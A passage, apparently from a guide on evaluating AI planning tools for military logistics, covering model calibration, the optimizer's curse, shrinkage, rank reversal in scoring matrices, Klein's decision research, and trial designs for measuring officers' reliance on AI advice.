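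AUROC measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The reviewers of software repairs scored between 0.51 and 0.58. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that on long web-research tasks, models' confidence in their finished answers had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the same tasks, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60, probably because the models often abandoned one line of search and began another.

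A researcher who finds a page that fits every clue perhaps has good reason to be confident. A plan on paper seems more like a software repair, which can look right and still fail. A tester should not assume that a planning tool will do as well as the web researchers did, and should record the tool's confidence only after the plan is complete.

Models look better calibrated on questions about world events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that all the models it examined were better calibrated than the prediction market used for comparison. The models' Brier scores were between 0.18 and 0.22. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) was less favourable. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227 on 300 market questions. The paper gives typical scores of 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The two sets of questions differed,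 so the scores aren't directly comparable.

More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, a caveat the institute also lists. Accurate forecasts of world events don't show that a model can judge its own plans, where overconfidence has been much larger, but they do suggest that this overconfidence isn't permanent. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training a fairly small model on about 2,100 forecasting questions reduced its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128.

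### How well people do

Officers also make poor estimates when they have to work quickly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges, who estimated the chances that statements about international affairs were true. The statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% every time.

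The officials did know something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. A randomly selected group spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. Its average score was 0.274, an improvement on the others' 0.291 but still worse than always saying 50%.

The survey also tested whether people overestimate the chance that whatever statement they are asked about is true. Half the participants might estimate the chance that one group had killed more civilians than another, while the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100%, but they came to 110%. Testers can check a planning tool the same way by asking for the chance that a convoy will arrive in time and, in a fresh session, the chance that it will be late.

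These were quick answers to a survey, and careful staff work may be better. The article cites Mandel and Barnes, who examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. A staff therefore can't assume that its officers are as overconfident as the survey's participants.

None of this measures error in estimates of hours or dollars. People generally underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a finance professional's estimates for a set of tasks averaged 12.5 hours, but the analysts who did the work took more than 18 hours on average. Part of the difference came from extra rules the analysts had to follow. Military plans can also change between the estimate and the work.

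A headquarters can get a more relevant baseline by having its logistics officers write down a time, a cost and an 80% range for the same trips the tool estimates.

### Why the top row tends to look too good

In the earlier example of 100 simulated routes, one route looked fastest because of simulator error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people choose the option with the best estimate and take that estimate at face value, the result tends to be worse than they expected, even if the estimates are right on average.

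Suppose three routes all truly take 20 hours. The tool's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 hours. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the lowest of three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true value:

20 − 0.85 × 4 = 16.6 hours

With 30 routes, the lowest estimate is expected to be about 2.04 standard deviations below the true time, or 11.8 hours, but the convoy still takes 20. This gap grows with the number of options the tool considered, so a tool that generates 30 routes and shows only the best three will have a top row as misleading as one that shows all 30.

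The problem is smaller when the options really differ. If the three routes take 16, 20 and 24 hours, the convoy takes about 2.2 hours longer than the top row shows, and the tool puts the fastest route first 73% of the time. These figures follow from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which replaced mistaken simulation results. The original results would have put the overrun at 0.9 hours.

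Testers can check for this effect by comparing the average signed error in the top rows with the average in all rows. If the estimates are accurate on average across all rows but 3 hours too short in the top rows, the selection is causing the error. Adding 3 hours to every estimate would make those in the other rows too long.

### Shrinkage and shared errors

The better repair is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average for similar options. Let m be that average, τ the standard deviation of the options' true times, and σ the standard deviation of the tool's errors. The corrected estimate is:

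m + w × (estimate − m), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

If the true times and the errors both vary by 4 hours, w is 0.5. With an average of 20 hours, an estimate of 12 hours then becomes 16. If all the routes truly take the same time, τ is 0 and every corrected estimate is 20 hours. Noisy estimates move further towards the average than precise ones.

Shrinkage keeps the estimates in the same order when they are all equally noisy, but can reorder them when some are noisier than others. Suppose a poorly mapped route has an estimate of 14 hours with an error of 8, and a well-known road has an estimate of 16 hours with an error of 2. If m is 20 and τ is 4, the corrected times are 18.8 and 16.8 hours, so the well-known road now ranks first.

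Testers have to choose the comparison group carefully. A six-hour estimate for a flight should be pulled towards the average for flights, not the average for trucks. Testers also need data on past trips to estimate m, τ and σ. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version of the method outperformed existing ones in tests at Meta, even when some of its assumptions were wrong. A headquarters with 15 recorded convoys has far less data than Meta, and should treat its corrected figures as rough.

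An error that adds or removes the same number of hours on every route doesn't cause this problem, because it leaves the order unchanged. In practice, errors are more often partly shared. Suppose each estimate's error again has a standard deviation of 4 hours, but the errors have a correlation of 0.75 between routes because the estimates use the same weather forecast. Only the part of the error that differs between routes affects the ranking. That part has a standard deviation of 2 hours, so the shortest of three estimates averages 18.3 hours instead of 16.6.

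If a tool underestimates the time for every course of action by the same amount, it can rank them correctly by speed and still cause a missed deadline. Testers should therefore check the ranking and the absolute times separately, and do the same for costs before anyone weighs time against cost.

### The outcomes nobody sees

A headquarters carries out only one plan, so the estimates for the plans it rejected usually go unchecked. This shrinks the sample and also biases it. In the earlier example, if officers always choose whichever of the three equal routes has the shortest estimated time, convoys will arrive an average of 3.4 hours later than estimated. A tester who sees only the records of those trips will conclude that the tool underestimates travel times, even though its estimates across all the routes are right on average.

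Overestimates can go uncorrected indefinitely, even while the tool appears to work well. If it estimates 60 hours for a sea route that takes 30, nobody will choose that route, so no journey will reveal the error.

The most direct remedy is to run exercises, where the organisers can send a convoy along a route that the staff rejected. They should choose the route at random, for example with a three-in-four chance for the top-ranked option and a one-in-four chance for the second. Testers can then give each result from the second option three times the weight to estimate the average error across both. But exercises are expensive, and trucks on a training area don't meet refugees or damaged roads.

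Historical records are much cheaper and may contain hundreds of trips. Testers give the tool only what planners knew on the day and compare its estimate with the logged time. If the tool uses a language model, the trips should be more recent than its training data, because otherwise the results may be in that data. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* applies the same rule to its market questions. Records also reflect past choices. If drivers used the mountain road only in good weather, the logged times will be shorter than the trip would take in a storm.

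Testers can check some of the tool's estimates even for a rejected plan. Option C was to go by sea and then by truck over the same bridge as option B. If the headquarters chose B, testers can use the convoy's log to check the tool's estimates for option C's loading and last stretch of road, but not for its voyage.

Simulation can show every option's outcome. Lee and colleagues copied saved Freeciv games, changed one thing in the copy, such as a civilisation's form of government, and played on. They could then score forecasts about events that never happened in the original game. Testers could do the same with a simulated resupply, and compare the tool's stated 90% chance that the convoy arrives in time with how often it does over many runs.

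Models that forecast Freeciv well also tended to do well on real-world questions, but the rank correlation across 30 models was only 0.43. Lee and colleagues warn that the game is simplified and its opponents follow fixed rules. If a planning tool took its "20 hours" from a simulator, running the trip again in that simulator will confirm the figure even if it is wrong.

Testers can get more from a few expensive exercises by using them to check the simulator. For example, they could run ten trips with real trucks, including some that the staff would have rejected, and simulate the same ten. If the simulator gives 20 hours for sea routes that took 30, testers can't rely on its times for other sea routes to judge the tool.

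## Testing the ranking when time and cost pull apart

The order of an option table depends on the estimates in it and on a judgement about what matters, such as how much money an hour is worth. Records of past convoys can't show whether the judgement built into the tool matches the commander's. Testers should therefore check the two separately. They can recalculate the order from the tool's own figures to catch arithmetic mistakes, then ask whether the commander would make the same trade between time and money.

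### Removing options that are worse in every way

Part of the ranking doesn't depend on how much time is worth. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose the tool also lists option G, a chartered aircraft that takes 6 hours and costs $3 million. Option A takes just as long and costs $900,000, so A dominates G. None of A, B and C dominates another, because each faster option costs more.

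A program can compare every pair of rows and flag any dominated option that ranks above the one that dominates it. If the estimates are accurate, such a ranking is wrong whatever the commander's priorities are.

But the result depends on which columns the table has. The repaired split delivery, option D, delivers the last supplies at hour 23 and costs $270,000. If the time column shows only when the last supplies arrive, option B dominates D, since B takes 20 hours and costs $200,000. A program would then delete the only option that delivers the medicines in 6 hours for less than $900,000. Separate time columns for urgent and other supplies would prevent this, so testers should check the list of criteria before a program removes any options.

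A dominated option may also be worth keeping as a fallback. If the aircraft for option A breaks down, G is the only other way to deliver the whole load in 6 hours.

### How a scoring matrix sets a price on time

Staffs often rank the remaining options with a weighted decision matrix. They score each option on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add the results. Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison* teaches the simplest version, the unweighted sum of ranks described earlier, in which the option with the lowest total ranks first.

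The weights can decide which option ranks first. Army Chemical Review (2016) gives an example in which two options tie at 3 points each and the lower score wins. Doubling the weight of the more important criterion makes one option win 4 to 5, and doubling the other weight instead makes the other option win by the same margin. It also warns that a very large weight on one criterion cancels out the rest. When two options are ranked 1 and 2 on each criterion, this happens once one weight exceeds all the others combined.

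Brender says risks to the mission should always outweigh risks to the force but leaves the size of the weights to the planner, so testers can't look up the correct weights in a manual.

Even equal weights involve a choice. Suppose a matrix uses the earlier worst-to-best scaling, this time from 0 to 1, with a weight of one half on each criterion. The resupply options then get these scores:

| Option | Time score | Cost score | Total |
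|---|---|---|---|
| A: by air | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B: by road | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| C: by sea and road | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, the full 24-hour range of times counts as much as the full $780,000 range of costs, so each hour is worth $32,500. That figure depends entirely on the most extreme options in the table, not on anyone's judgment of what an hour is worth. Mukhametzyanov's *Basic Principles and Techniques of Normalization* describes the general problem that scaling can give some criteria priority over others when their ranges differ.

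### How a useless option changes the winner

Adding option G to the matrix raises A's score to 0.86 and B's to 0.69, while C stays at 0.50 and G also scores 0.50. A now ranks above B, although neither course of action has changed and nobody would choose G.

Adding G changes the winner because it widens the range of costs from $780,000 to $2.88 million. The $700,000 difference between A and B now changes the cost score by only 0.24, down from 0.90. The implicit price of an hour saved rises from $32,500 to $120,000.

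This kind of change, in which adding or removing one option reverses the order of two others, is called a rank reversal. In *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, Aires and Ferreira (2018) trace the discussion to Belton and Gear's 1983 work on a different scoring method. In *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, Shyur and Shih (2024) examine how worst-to-best scaling and one alternative to it affect reversals in a method that ranks options by their distance from an ideal.

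Removing dominated options first would have eliminated G, but an option that isn't dominated can also change the order of A and B. Suppose option H, a chartered jet, takes 5 hours and costs $3 million. Nothing dominates H because it is the fastest option, yet only a commander willing to pay an extra $2.1 million to save one hour would prefer it to A. With H added instead of G, A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.69, so A again overtakes B.

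Developers can prevent these reversals by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at 0 and 48 hours and at $0 and $3 million. A new option within those limits then doesn't change the other options' scores. But with equal weights on those scales, an hour counts as much as $62,500, and somebody has to justify that figure.

Testers can look for rank reversals without seeing the tool's formula. They add a dominated option to the mission, rerun the tool, and check whether the other rows keep their order. They can also switch from hours to minutes, which should not change the ranking. The order may justifiably change if the new option provides information about the old ones. For example, if the charter company charges $3 million because fuel has become scarce, the estimate for A may need to change too.

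### Stating the trade-off directly

A better method is to state the price of time openly. If v is the value of saving one hour, the best option is the one with the lowest total:

cost + v × hours

Option A beats B if v is above $50,000, because A saves 14 hours and costs $700,000 more. Option B beats C if v is above $8,000, because B saves 10 hours and costs $80,000 more.

| Value of an hour saved | Best option |
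|---|---|
| Below $8,000 | C: by sea and road |
| $8,000 to $50,000 | B: by road |
| Above $50,000 | A: by air |

These ranges explain the earlier reversal. The matrix's hidden price was $32,500 before G was added to the table, which favours B, and $120,000 afterwards, which favours A.

Few commanders will have an hourly price in mind, but they can answer two questions. Is it worth $700,000 to have the load 14 hours sooner? Is it worth $80,000 to have it 10 hours sooner? A commander who answers no to the first and yes to the second wants option B, even without naming an exact price. *Enhancing the military decision making process with a simple multi-attribute scoring heuristic* (2010) also proposes giving commanders a sensitivity analysis, which shows how changes in the inputs affect the recommendation.

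A constant hourly price doesn't suit every mission. If the base runs out of water after 24 hours, the 25th hour matters far more than the seventh. In that case testers should apply the deadline first, which rules out C, and then ask what arriving earlier is worth.

Using a constant hourly price can also hide useful options. If B cost $500,000 instead of $200,000, neither A nor C would dominate it, but no hourly price would make it the best of the three. C would rank first at $30,000 an hour, and A would at $35,000. Yet a commander with a budget of $600,000 and a 24-hour deadline could choose only B. Hamel and Kostner (2023) propose a method that considers a whole set of weights at once instead of fixing one in advance, and it can also detect such options.

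Tools based on language models may rank options without a visible formula. Testers can still estimate the dollar value of an hour saved that the ranking implies, by lowering the cost of option A in steps until it overtakes B. If A overtakes B at $480,000, it costs $280,000 more than B and saves 14 hours, which implies a value of $20,000 an hour.

They can then restore A's cost and raise B's until C ranks above B. If that happens only when B costs $720,000, the ranking implies a price of $60,000 an hour. A deadline between 20 and 30 hours could explain the difference. Without such a deadline, the tool is probably not applying a consistent price. Testers should run each step several times.

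### When the ranges overlap

The calculations so far use a single time for each option. Suppose a tool compares two roads that cost the same. It estimates 20 hours for the northern road, with an 80% range of about 15 to 25, and 22 hours for the southern road, with an 80% range of about 17 to 27. The ranges overlap heavily, so an officer may conclude that the ranking means nothing.

If each time has a standard deviation of 4 hours and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the northern road will be faster about 64% of the time. If the same storms slow travel on both roads, so that their times have a correlation of 0.9, the figure rises to about 87%. The printed ranges are identical in both cases, so their overlap alone doesn't show how often the northern road will be faster. Simulating both roads with the same weather, as in the earlier comparison of B and C, would let the tool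 print that percentage beside the ranking.

If every hour has the same value, the northern road is the better choice even at 64%, because it saves two hours on average. At $30,000 an hour, that saving is worth only $60,000, so if the southern road were $80,000 cheaper, it should rank first.

A deadline can reverse the order too. Suppose the southern road still takes 22 hours on average, but with a standard deviation of only 1 hour. With a limit of 24 hours, a convoy would be late about 16% of the time on the northern road and about 2% on the southern one. A commander who mainly wants to meet the deadline should choose the southern road, although it is slower on average.

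Some tools may mark close options as tied, which raises the same problem of chains as grouping near-copies of a route. If any gap of up to two hours counts as a tie, a 22-hour route is tied with both a 20-hour route and a 24-hour route, but the 20-hour and 24-hour routes are not tied with each other.

### Rank correlation and regret

Once testers have worked out the right order for a mission, they need a score for how close the tool came. Kendall's rank correlation compares every pair of options:

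τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a complete reversal. Suppose five options are truly worth 100, 60, 55, 50 and 45 to the commander. They form ten pairs. If the tool swaps the first two options, it orders nine pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so the correlation is 0.8. Swapping the last two instead also gives 0.8.

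The commander loses much more from the first mistake than from the second. A commander who takes the top row after the first mistake gets an option worth 60 instead of 100, a regret of 40. After the second mistake, the top row is still the best option, so the regret is 0.

Correlation can even favour the worse tool. If a tool puts the best option first and reverses the other four, it orders only four of the ten pairs correctly and the correlation is −0.2, but its top option still has a regret of 0. A tester who compared tools by correlation alone would prefer the tool that swapped the first two options, whose top option has a regret of 40.

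The lower rows matter when the first choice becomes unavailable. If a storm rules out the best option, the tool that reversed the other four recommends one worth 45 to the officer, although one worth 60 is available. Testers should calculate regret again with the top row removed.

With a stated price of time, regret can be measured in dollars, which commanders can judge. At $30,000 an hour, the totals for A, B and C are $1.08 million, $800,000 and $1.02 million, so a tool that puts A first causes a regret of $280,000. Mistakes cause less regret near a price where the best option changes. At $52,000 an hour, A is the best option, but putting B first causes a regret of only $28,000.

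For options that nobody carried out, the true times and costs will usually have to come from exercises or simulations. Testers should report the largest regret as well as the average, because the average can hide one disastrous recommendation among 50 good ones.

### What the table leaves out

Much of what commanders care about has no obvious unit of measurement. In *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a Marine Corps University training module, the commander considers tempo, risk, logistics, political or international factors, the effect on the enemy's main sources of strength, and possible friendly casualties. A tool that works from hours and dollars can easily leave most of these out.

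Brender advises planners to leave out factors they can't quantify, such as public sentiment or an enemy's resolve, because military action affects these only indirectly, through things planners can count. This is a reasonable way to keep a matrix simple, but his reasoning is a poor basis for omitting risk to civilians, because a convoy can harm them directly even if no one has estimated the chance.

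Mentioning such a risk in a note under the table may not be enough. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios et al., 2024) reports 21 experiments, with more than 23,000 participants, on whether people give more weight to whatever appears as a number. In one, 1,000 people chose between an expensive hotel with a high rating and a cheaper one with a lower rating. They saw either the price or the rating as a number and the other as a row of symbols. When the rating was a number, 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel, compared with 33.0% when the price was a number.

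The symbols conveyed almost the same information as the numbers, so missing information probably does not explain the effect. In a similar choice between restaurants, participants were about equally likely to call cost the more important factor whether or not it appeared as a number, so they probably did not take the number as a sign of importance. Chang and colleagues conclude that numbers have more influence because they are easier to compare, and the effect was weaker when the numbers were harder to process.

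In the eight main experiments, people chose among options such as hotels, job candidates and charities, so the effect on officers could be larger or smaller. People who felt more comfortable with numbers were more susceptible, so being confident with figures may not protect an officer. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* advises presenters to stress the size of anything they can't quantify.

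The tool could rate each option's political risk from 1 to 10, but the ratings are useful only if each point on the scale has a defined meaning and the tool gives similar ratings when testers rerun it. Otherwise, a guess is added to the total as if it were a measured cost.

A break-even question can replace a rating. Suppose option B's road, unlike C's, runs through a town crowded with refugees. With time valued at $30,000 an hour, B leads C by $220,000. The staff can ask the commander whether keeping the trucks out of the town is worth at least $220,000. If so, C should rank above B. Unlawful options should be excluded before this comparison.

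The loss of later choices is also easy to miss. Option A might tie up the only available aircraft for a day. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the headquarters will need it elsewhere, and that hiring another at short notice would cost $1 million. Using the aircraft would then add $100,000, on average, to the cost of option A. At $55,000 an hour, A leads B by only $70,000, so B would rank first. If no replacement would be available at any price, the table should include a written note instead of a dollar figure.

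Testers can check whether a tool accounts for such things at all by writing two versions of a mission with the same times and costs, one with refugees on B's road and one without. If the ranking, the estimates and the accompanying text are identical, the tool has ignored the refugees.

### Klein's objection to comparing options

A ranked table is useful only if comparing several options is a good way to decide. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied military planners and firefighters, argued that experienced commanders rarely decide that way. In *Strategies of Decision Making* (1989), he criticised the Army's advice to list options, weight criteria and add up scores, because officers under time pressure could seldom follow it.

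He called his alternative the recognition-primed decision model. An experienced commander recognises a situation as typical, and a typical response comes to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out, fixes any problems, and considers another option only if the first can't be repaired. The aim is to find an option that works, even if it isn't the best one.

The model came from a study of officers commanding firefighters. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed the officers about unusual incidents and examined 156 decision points. In over 80% of these, the officers had recognised a typical situation and a typical response. The researchers found evidence that officers had compared options side by side in fewer than 12%.

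Planning staffs also rarely compared options. In a five-hour exercise, Klein's team counted 27 decisions by an Army brigade planning staff and estimated that about 20 took less than a minute each. Only one decision showed any evidence of a side-by-side comparison. In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, Klein (1997) reports that Navy officers on air-defence cruisers compared options in fewer than 5% of their decisions during real incidents.

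How often people compare options doesn't show whether they would do better by comparing more. Much of the evidence also comes from interviews, and Klein acknowledges that people may misremember or distort their reasons. A commander might briefly weigh two options and later recall only the one they chose.

A chess experiment tested the quality of first ideas more directly. Klein and his colleagues gave 16 skilled players four difficult positions and recorded the first move they mentioned in each. Grandmasters had judged 41 of these 64 moves (64%) playable, compared with 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%). First ideas were therefore much better than random choices, but 23 of them were not judged playable. The comparison also doesn't show how much better the players would have done by considering several moves.

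Schmitt and Klein go further in *A Recognitional Planning Model*, saying that in their observation, requiring several COAs does not improve plans. They also cite an earlier study in which a commander produced better options than his staff in a fraction of the time. That study is a good reason to involve the commander early, but it doesn't show that the commander's first option would beat the best of several.

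Klein still thought comparing options suited novices, decisions with plenty of time, choices that someone has to justify to others, disputes between people with different concerns, and problems that need an optimal answer or complex calculation. A headquarters deciding whether to spend an extra $700,000 on an airlift meets several of these conditions, while a convoy leader who finds the road flooded and has ten minutes to choose another meets few.

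Software weakens his objection about time, because a tool can score three options in seconds. He also complains that scoring methods make it inconvenient to improve an option, because any change means restarting the evaluation. Software may fix this too. Testers can check by delaying option B's departure by three hours and seeing whether the tool updates the arrival time, cost and ranking without anyone re-entering the mission.

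Klein also argued that people find it hardest to choose between options that are nearly equal, which is when the choice matters least. The $28,000 regret for a commander who values an hour at $52,000 is an example. But similar scores mean the choice matters little only if the scores reflect what the commander values. A and C tied at 0.50 in the first matrix, yet C is $1.62 million worse than A for a commander who values an hour at $100,000.

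Klein, like Brender, also complained of throwaway options, which officers had already rejected and added "to round out the field". This criticism applies equally to software. A former officer recalls in ShadowBox Training's *RPD* that staffs customarily put their preferred option in the middle. Once, the battalion commander chose the outlandish alternative instead, hoping to surprise the enemy, and the unit did poorly in the exercise. Testers can look for filler in a tool's table by counting how many rows would be best for some plausible deadline, budget or value of time, since a table where only one row would ever be best offers no real choice.

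Whether a commander's first idea deserves trust also depends on the commander's experience. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors in judgement, conclude that the reliability of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. An officer who has sent 50 convoys along the same road and seen when each arrived meets both conditions better than one planning a first delivery by sea.

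If officers do take the first workable option, they may never read past the top row, so regret from that row matters more than the order of the other rows. Schmitt and Klein propose that the staff develop one plan and test it against several possible enemy actions, with software helping to work out the details. Testers can also try a planning tool in that role by asking an officer for a first plan, letting the tool look for faults in it, and comparing the regret of the original plan, the corrected plan and the top row of the tool's own table.

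## Designing a trial of how officers use the advice

To find out whether officers read only the top row of the tool's ranking, testers have to watch them choose. Testers also need to know what each officer would have chosen without the tool, because an officer who picks option B after the tool recommends it may be following the advice or may have wanted B anyway.

### Recording a choice before the advice

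The usual solution is to have the officer read the mission and record a choice, then see the tool's table and keep or change that choice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 20 of which used this two-step method. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that recording the first choice lets testers calculate how well the person and the tool could have done if their judgements had been combined perfectly.

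Asking officers for their own choice before showing them the advice can change the behaviour the trial is meant to measure. An officer who has already written down "send the convoy" may defend that choice, or may read the tool's ranking more critically than someone who saw it from the start. Some officers would also change their minds on a second look even without advice.

Testers can measure both effects by randomly assigning officers to three groups. The first group records a choice, sees the table and chooses again. The second records a choice, gets the same extra time without the table, and chooses again. The third has the table from the start, as officers in a real headquarters might. If the share of right choices rises by 12 percentage points in the first group and by 4 in the second, the table accounts for 8 of the 12 points.

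Each officer can plan several missions, but decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other. If m is the number of missions per officer and r is the correlation between two decisions by the same officer, testers should divide the total number of decisions by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten missions per officer and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. Forty officers make 400 decisions, which give about as much information as 211 independent ones.

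### Seeding errors at a known rate

A good tool may make too few mistakes during a trial for testers to see how officers react to them. Testers therefore seed errors into its advice, such as a top-ranked course of action that sends loaded trucks over a bridge too weak to carry them.

The officer must be able to find the error from the mission papers. For example, if the AI's table recommends sending a convoy over a bridge that can't carry it, the papers should give the bridge's weight limit. Without that information, trusting the table is reasonable, and an officer's approval is little evidence of automation bias. Testers should also rotate the errors, so that half the officers get a faulty table for a given mission and the other half get a sound one. Otherwise the faulty tables might happen to fall on the hardest missions.

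The error rate is harder to choose. Frequent errors produce data quickly but may teach officers to distrust the tool. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A trial with many errors may therefore make officers look more careful than they would be with a reliable tool.

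A low error rate is more realistic but requires many more decisions. To collect 80 decisions with wrong advice, testers need 400 decisions at a rate of 20% and 1,600 at 5%. If resources allow, they should run separate groups at both rates to see whether the officers behave differently. Testers should tell officers as much about the tool's reliability as real users would hear, and tell them afterwards about the errors they planted.

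### Four outcomes and their denominators

Advice can be right or wrong, and an officer can follow or reject it, which makes four possible outcomes. Suppose 40 officers make 400 decisions, and testers deliberately rank a wrong course of action first in 80 of them. A choice counts as right if its regret is below a limit set beforehand. This table shows fictional results.

| First choice | Tool's top row | Decisions | Final choice right | Final choice wrong |
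|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 224 | 224 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 96 | 60 | 36 |
| Right | Wrong | 56 | 42 | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 | 0 | 24 |

Officers followed right advice 60 times and rejected it 36 times. They followed wrong advice 14 times and rejected it 42 times. These counts leave out the 224 decisions in which the officer and the tool were both right from the start, because the officer would probably have made the same choice without the tool. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the officer's first choice and the advice agree.

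Such cases can make up most of a trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI help. The pathologists confirmed a correct diagnosis in 82.2% of them and corrected a wrong one in 9.1%. The 82.2% figure is reassuring about accuracy but shows almost nothing about how the pathologists used the advice.

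The 14 harmful switches in the fictional trial make up 3.5% of all 400 decisions, 17.5% of the 80 with wrong advice, and 25% of the 56 in which the advice was wrong and the officer had first chosen correctly. The last percentage measures how often wrong advice led officers to abandon a right choice. The equivalent measure for right advice is how often officers rejected it when their first choice was wrong, which they did in 36 of 96 decisions (37.5%).

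Researchers usually report the favourable versions of these two rates, using formulas such as those in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

relative self-reliance = right choices kept ÷ cases with a right first choice and wrong advice = 42/56 = 75%

relative AI reliance = right advice adopted ÷ cases with a wrong first choice and right advice = 60/96 = 62.5%

Separate denominators matter because the testers choose the error rate. If they had seeded only 20 errors and the officers had behaved the same way, harmful switches would have fallen from 3.5% of all decisions to under 1%, but relative self-reliance would still have been 75%.

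Definitions of over-reliance also vary. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 experiments used an older definition, which counts a wrong final choice after wrong advice as over-reliance even if the person's first choice was also wrong. In the fictional trial, this definition adds the 24 decisions in the bottom row and gives 38 out of 80, or 47.5%. Because the rate depends on the definition, testers should publish the full table along with any rate.

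A medical trial provides real figures for these rates. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians a total of 736 questions about skin disease, before and after showing them an AI's answer. The physicians adopted right advice in 110 of the 171 cases (64.3%) where their first answer was wrong. They kept a right answer in 31 of the 48 cases (64.6%) where the AI was wrong.

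Wrong advice therefore led the physicians to abandon 17 right answers, which is 2% of all their decisions but 35% of the 48 cases in which this could have happened. Because the AI's natural mistakes produced only 48 such cases, the 95% interval for the 64.6% is wide, from 51% to 78%. The published counts also imply that physicians abandoned six right answers with which the AI had agreed, and neither rate includes those.

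An overall score can also rise while officers get no better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of decisions with appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

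### Officer alone, tool alone and officer with tool

In the fictional trial, the officers' first choices were right 70% of the time, the tool's top-ranked options 80%, and the officers' final choices 81.5%. If the officers had always chosen correctly between their first choice and the tool's, they would have been right 94% of the time, missing only the 24 decisions in which both were wrong.

In practice, people using an AI's advice can do worse than the AI alone. Chanda and colleagues report that the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help. Their counts imply that the AI's answers were right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better on these questions by always accepting them. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises other medical trials in which doctors using a language model did not necessarily outperform the model alone.

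With seeded errors, however, the "tool alone" figure depends on how many errors the testers added. If they know the tool's real error rate, e, from earlier tests, they can estimate the officers' accuracy in normal use:

(1 − e) × accuracy with right advice + e × accuracy with wrong advice

In the fictional trial, the officers made the right decision in 284 of 320 cases when the advice was right (88.75%) and in 42 of 80 when it was wrong (52.5%). If the tool's error rate in real use were 5%, officers using it would be right about 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the tool alone. If the error rate were 40%, the officers would be right about 74% of the time and the tool alone 60%. The tool alone does better whenever its error rate is below about 18%.

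This estimate assumes that officers treat reliable and unreliable tools the same way, so groups with different error rates are useful. A lower score for officers with the tool doesn't show who should decide, because officers may catch the few errors that would do the most damage. Testers should therefore compare regret as well as the share of right choices.

### How reliance changes with practice

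Officers may use the tool differently after a month than on the first day. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with this possibility.

In one proposed design, some people always have the tool, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and others lose it at different times. Comparing experienced users with first-time users shows the effect of habit. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether using it has weakened or improved their own judgement.

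Many trials instead randomize whether to show the advice for each decision. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can misestimate the advice's effect. Suppose, in their model of growing automation bias, that each decision has two possible answers and the tool is right 80% of the time. Seeing the advice makes officers agree with the tool 10 percentage points more often at first, and 30 points more often once they are used to it. Each extra point of agreement adds 0.6 points of accuracy (0.8 minus 0.2), so regular users gain 18 points. In a trial that shows the advice for only half the decisions, officers build up only half the habit, so agreement rises by only 20 points and the trial measures a gain of 12 points in accuracy.

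In simulations of growing automation bias, the staggered design needed between 175 and about 3,700 participants to become more accurate than randomising each decision, depending on how strong the habit was. With a few dozen officers, it may be better to give half of them the tool throughout and the other half no tool. This measures the tool's total effect but can't separate the effect of habit from that of first seeing the tool.

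### Shuffling the rows

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the tool makes a single recommendation, but an option table lists several. An officer may choose the top row because the tool ranked it first or just because it is at the top.

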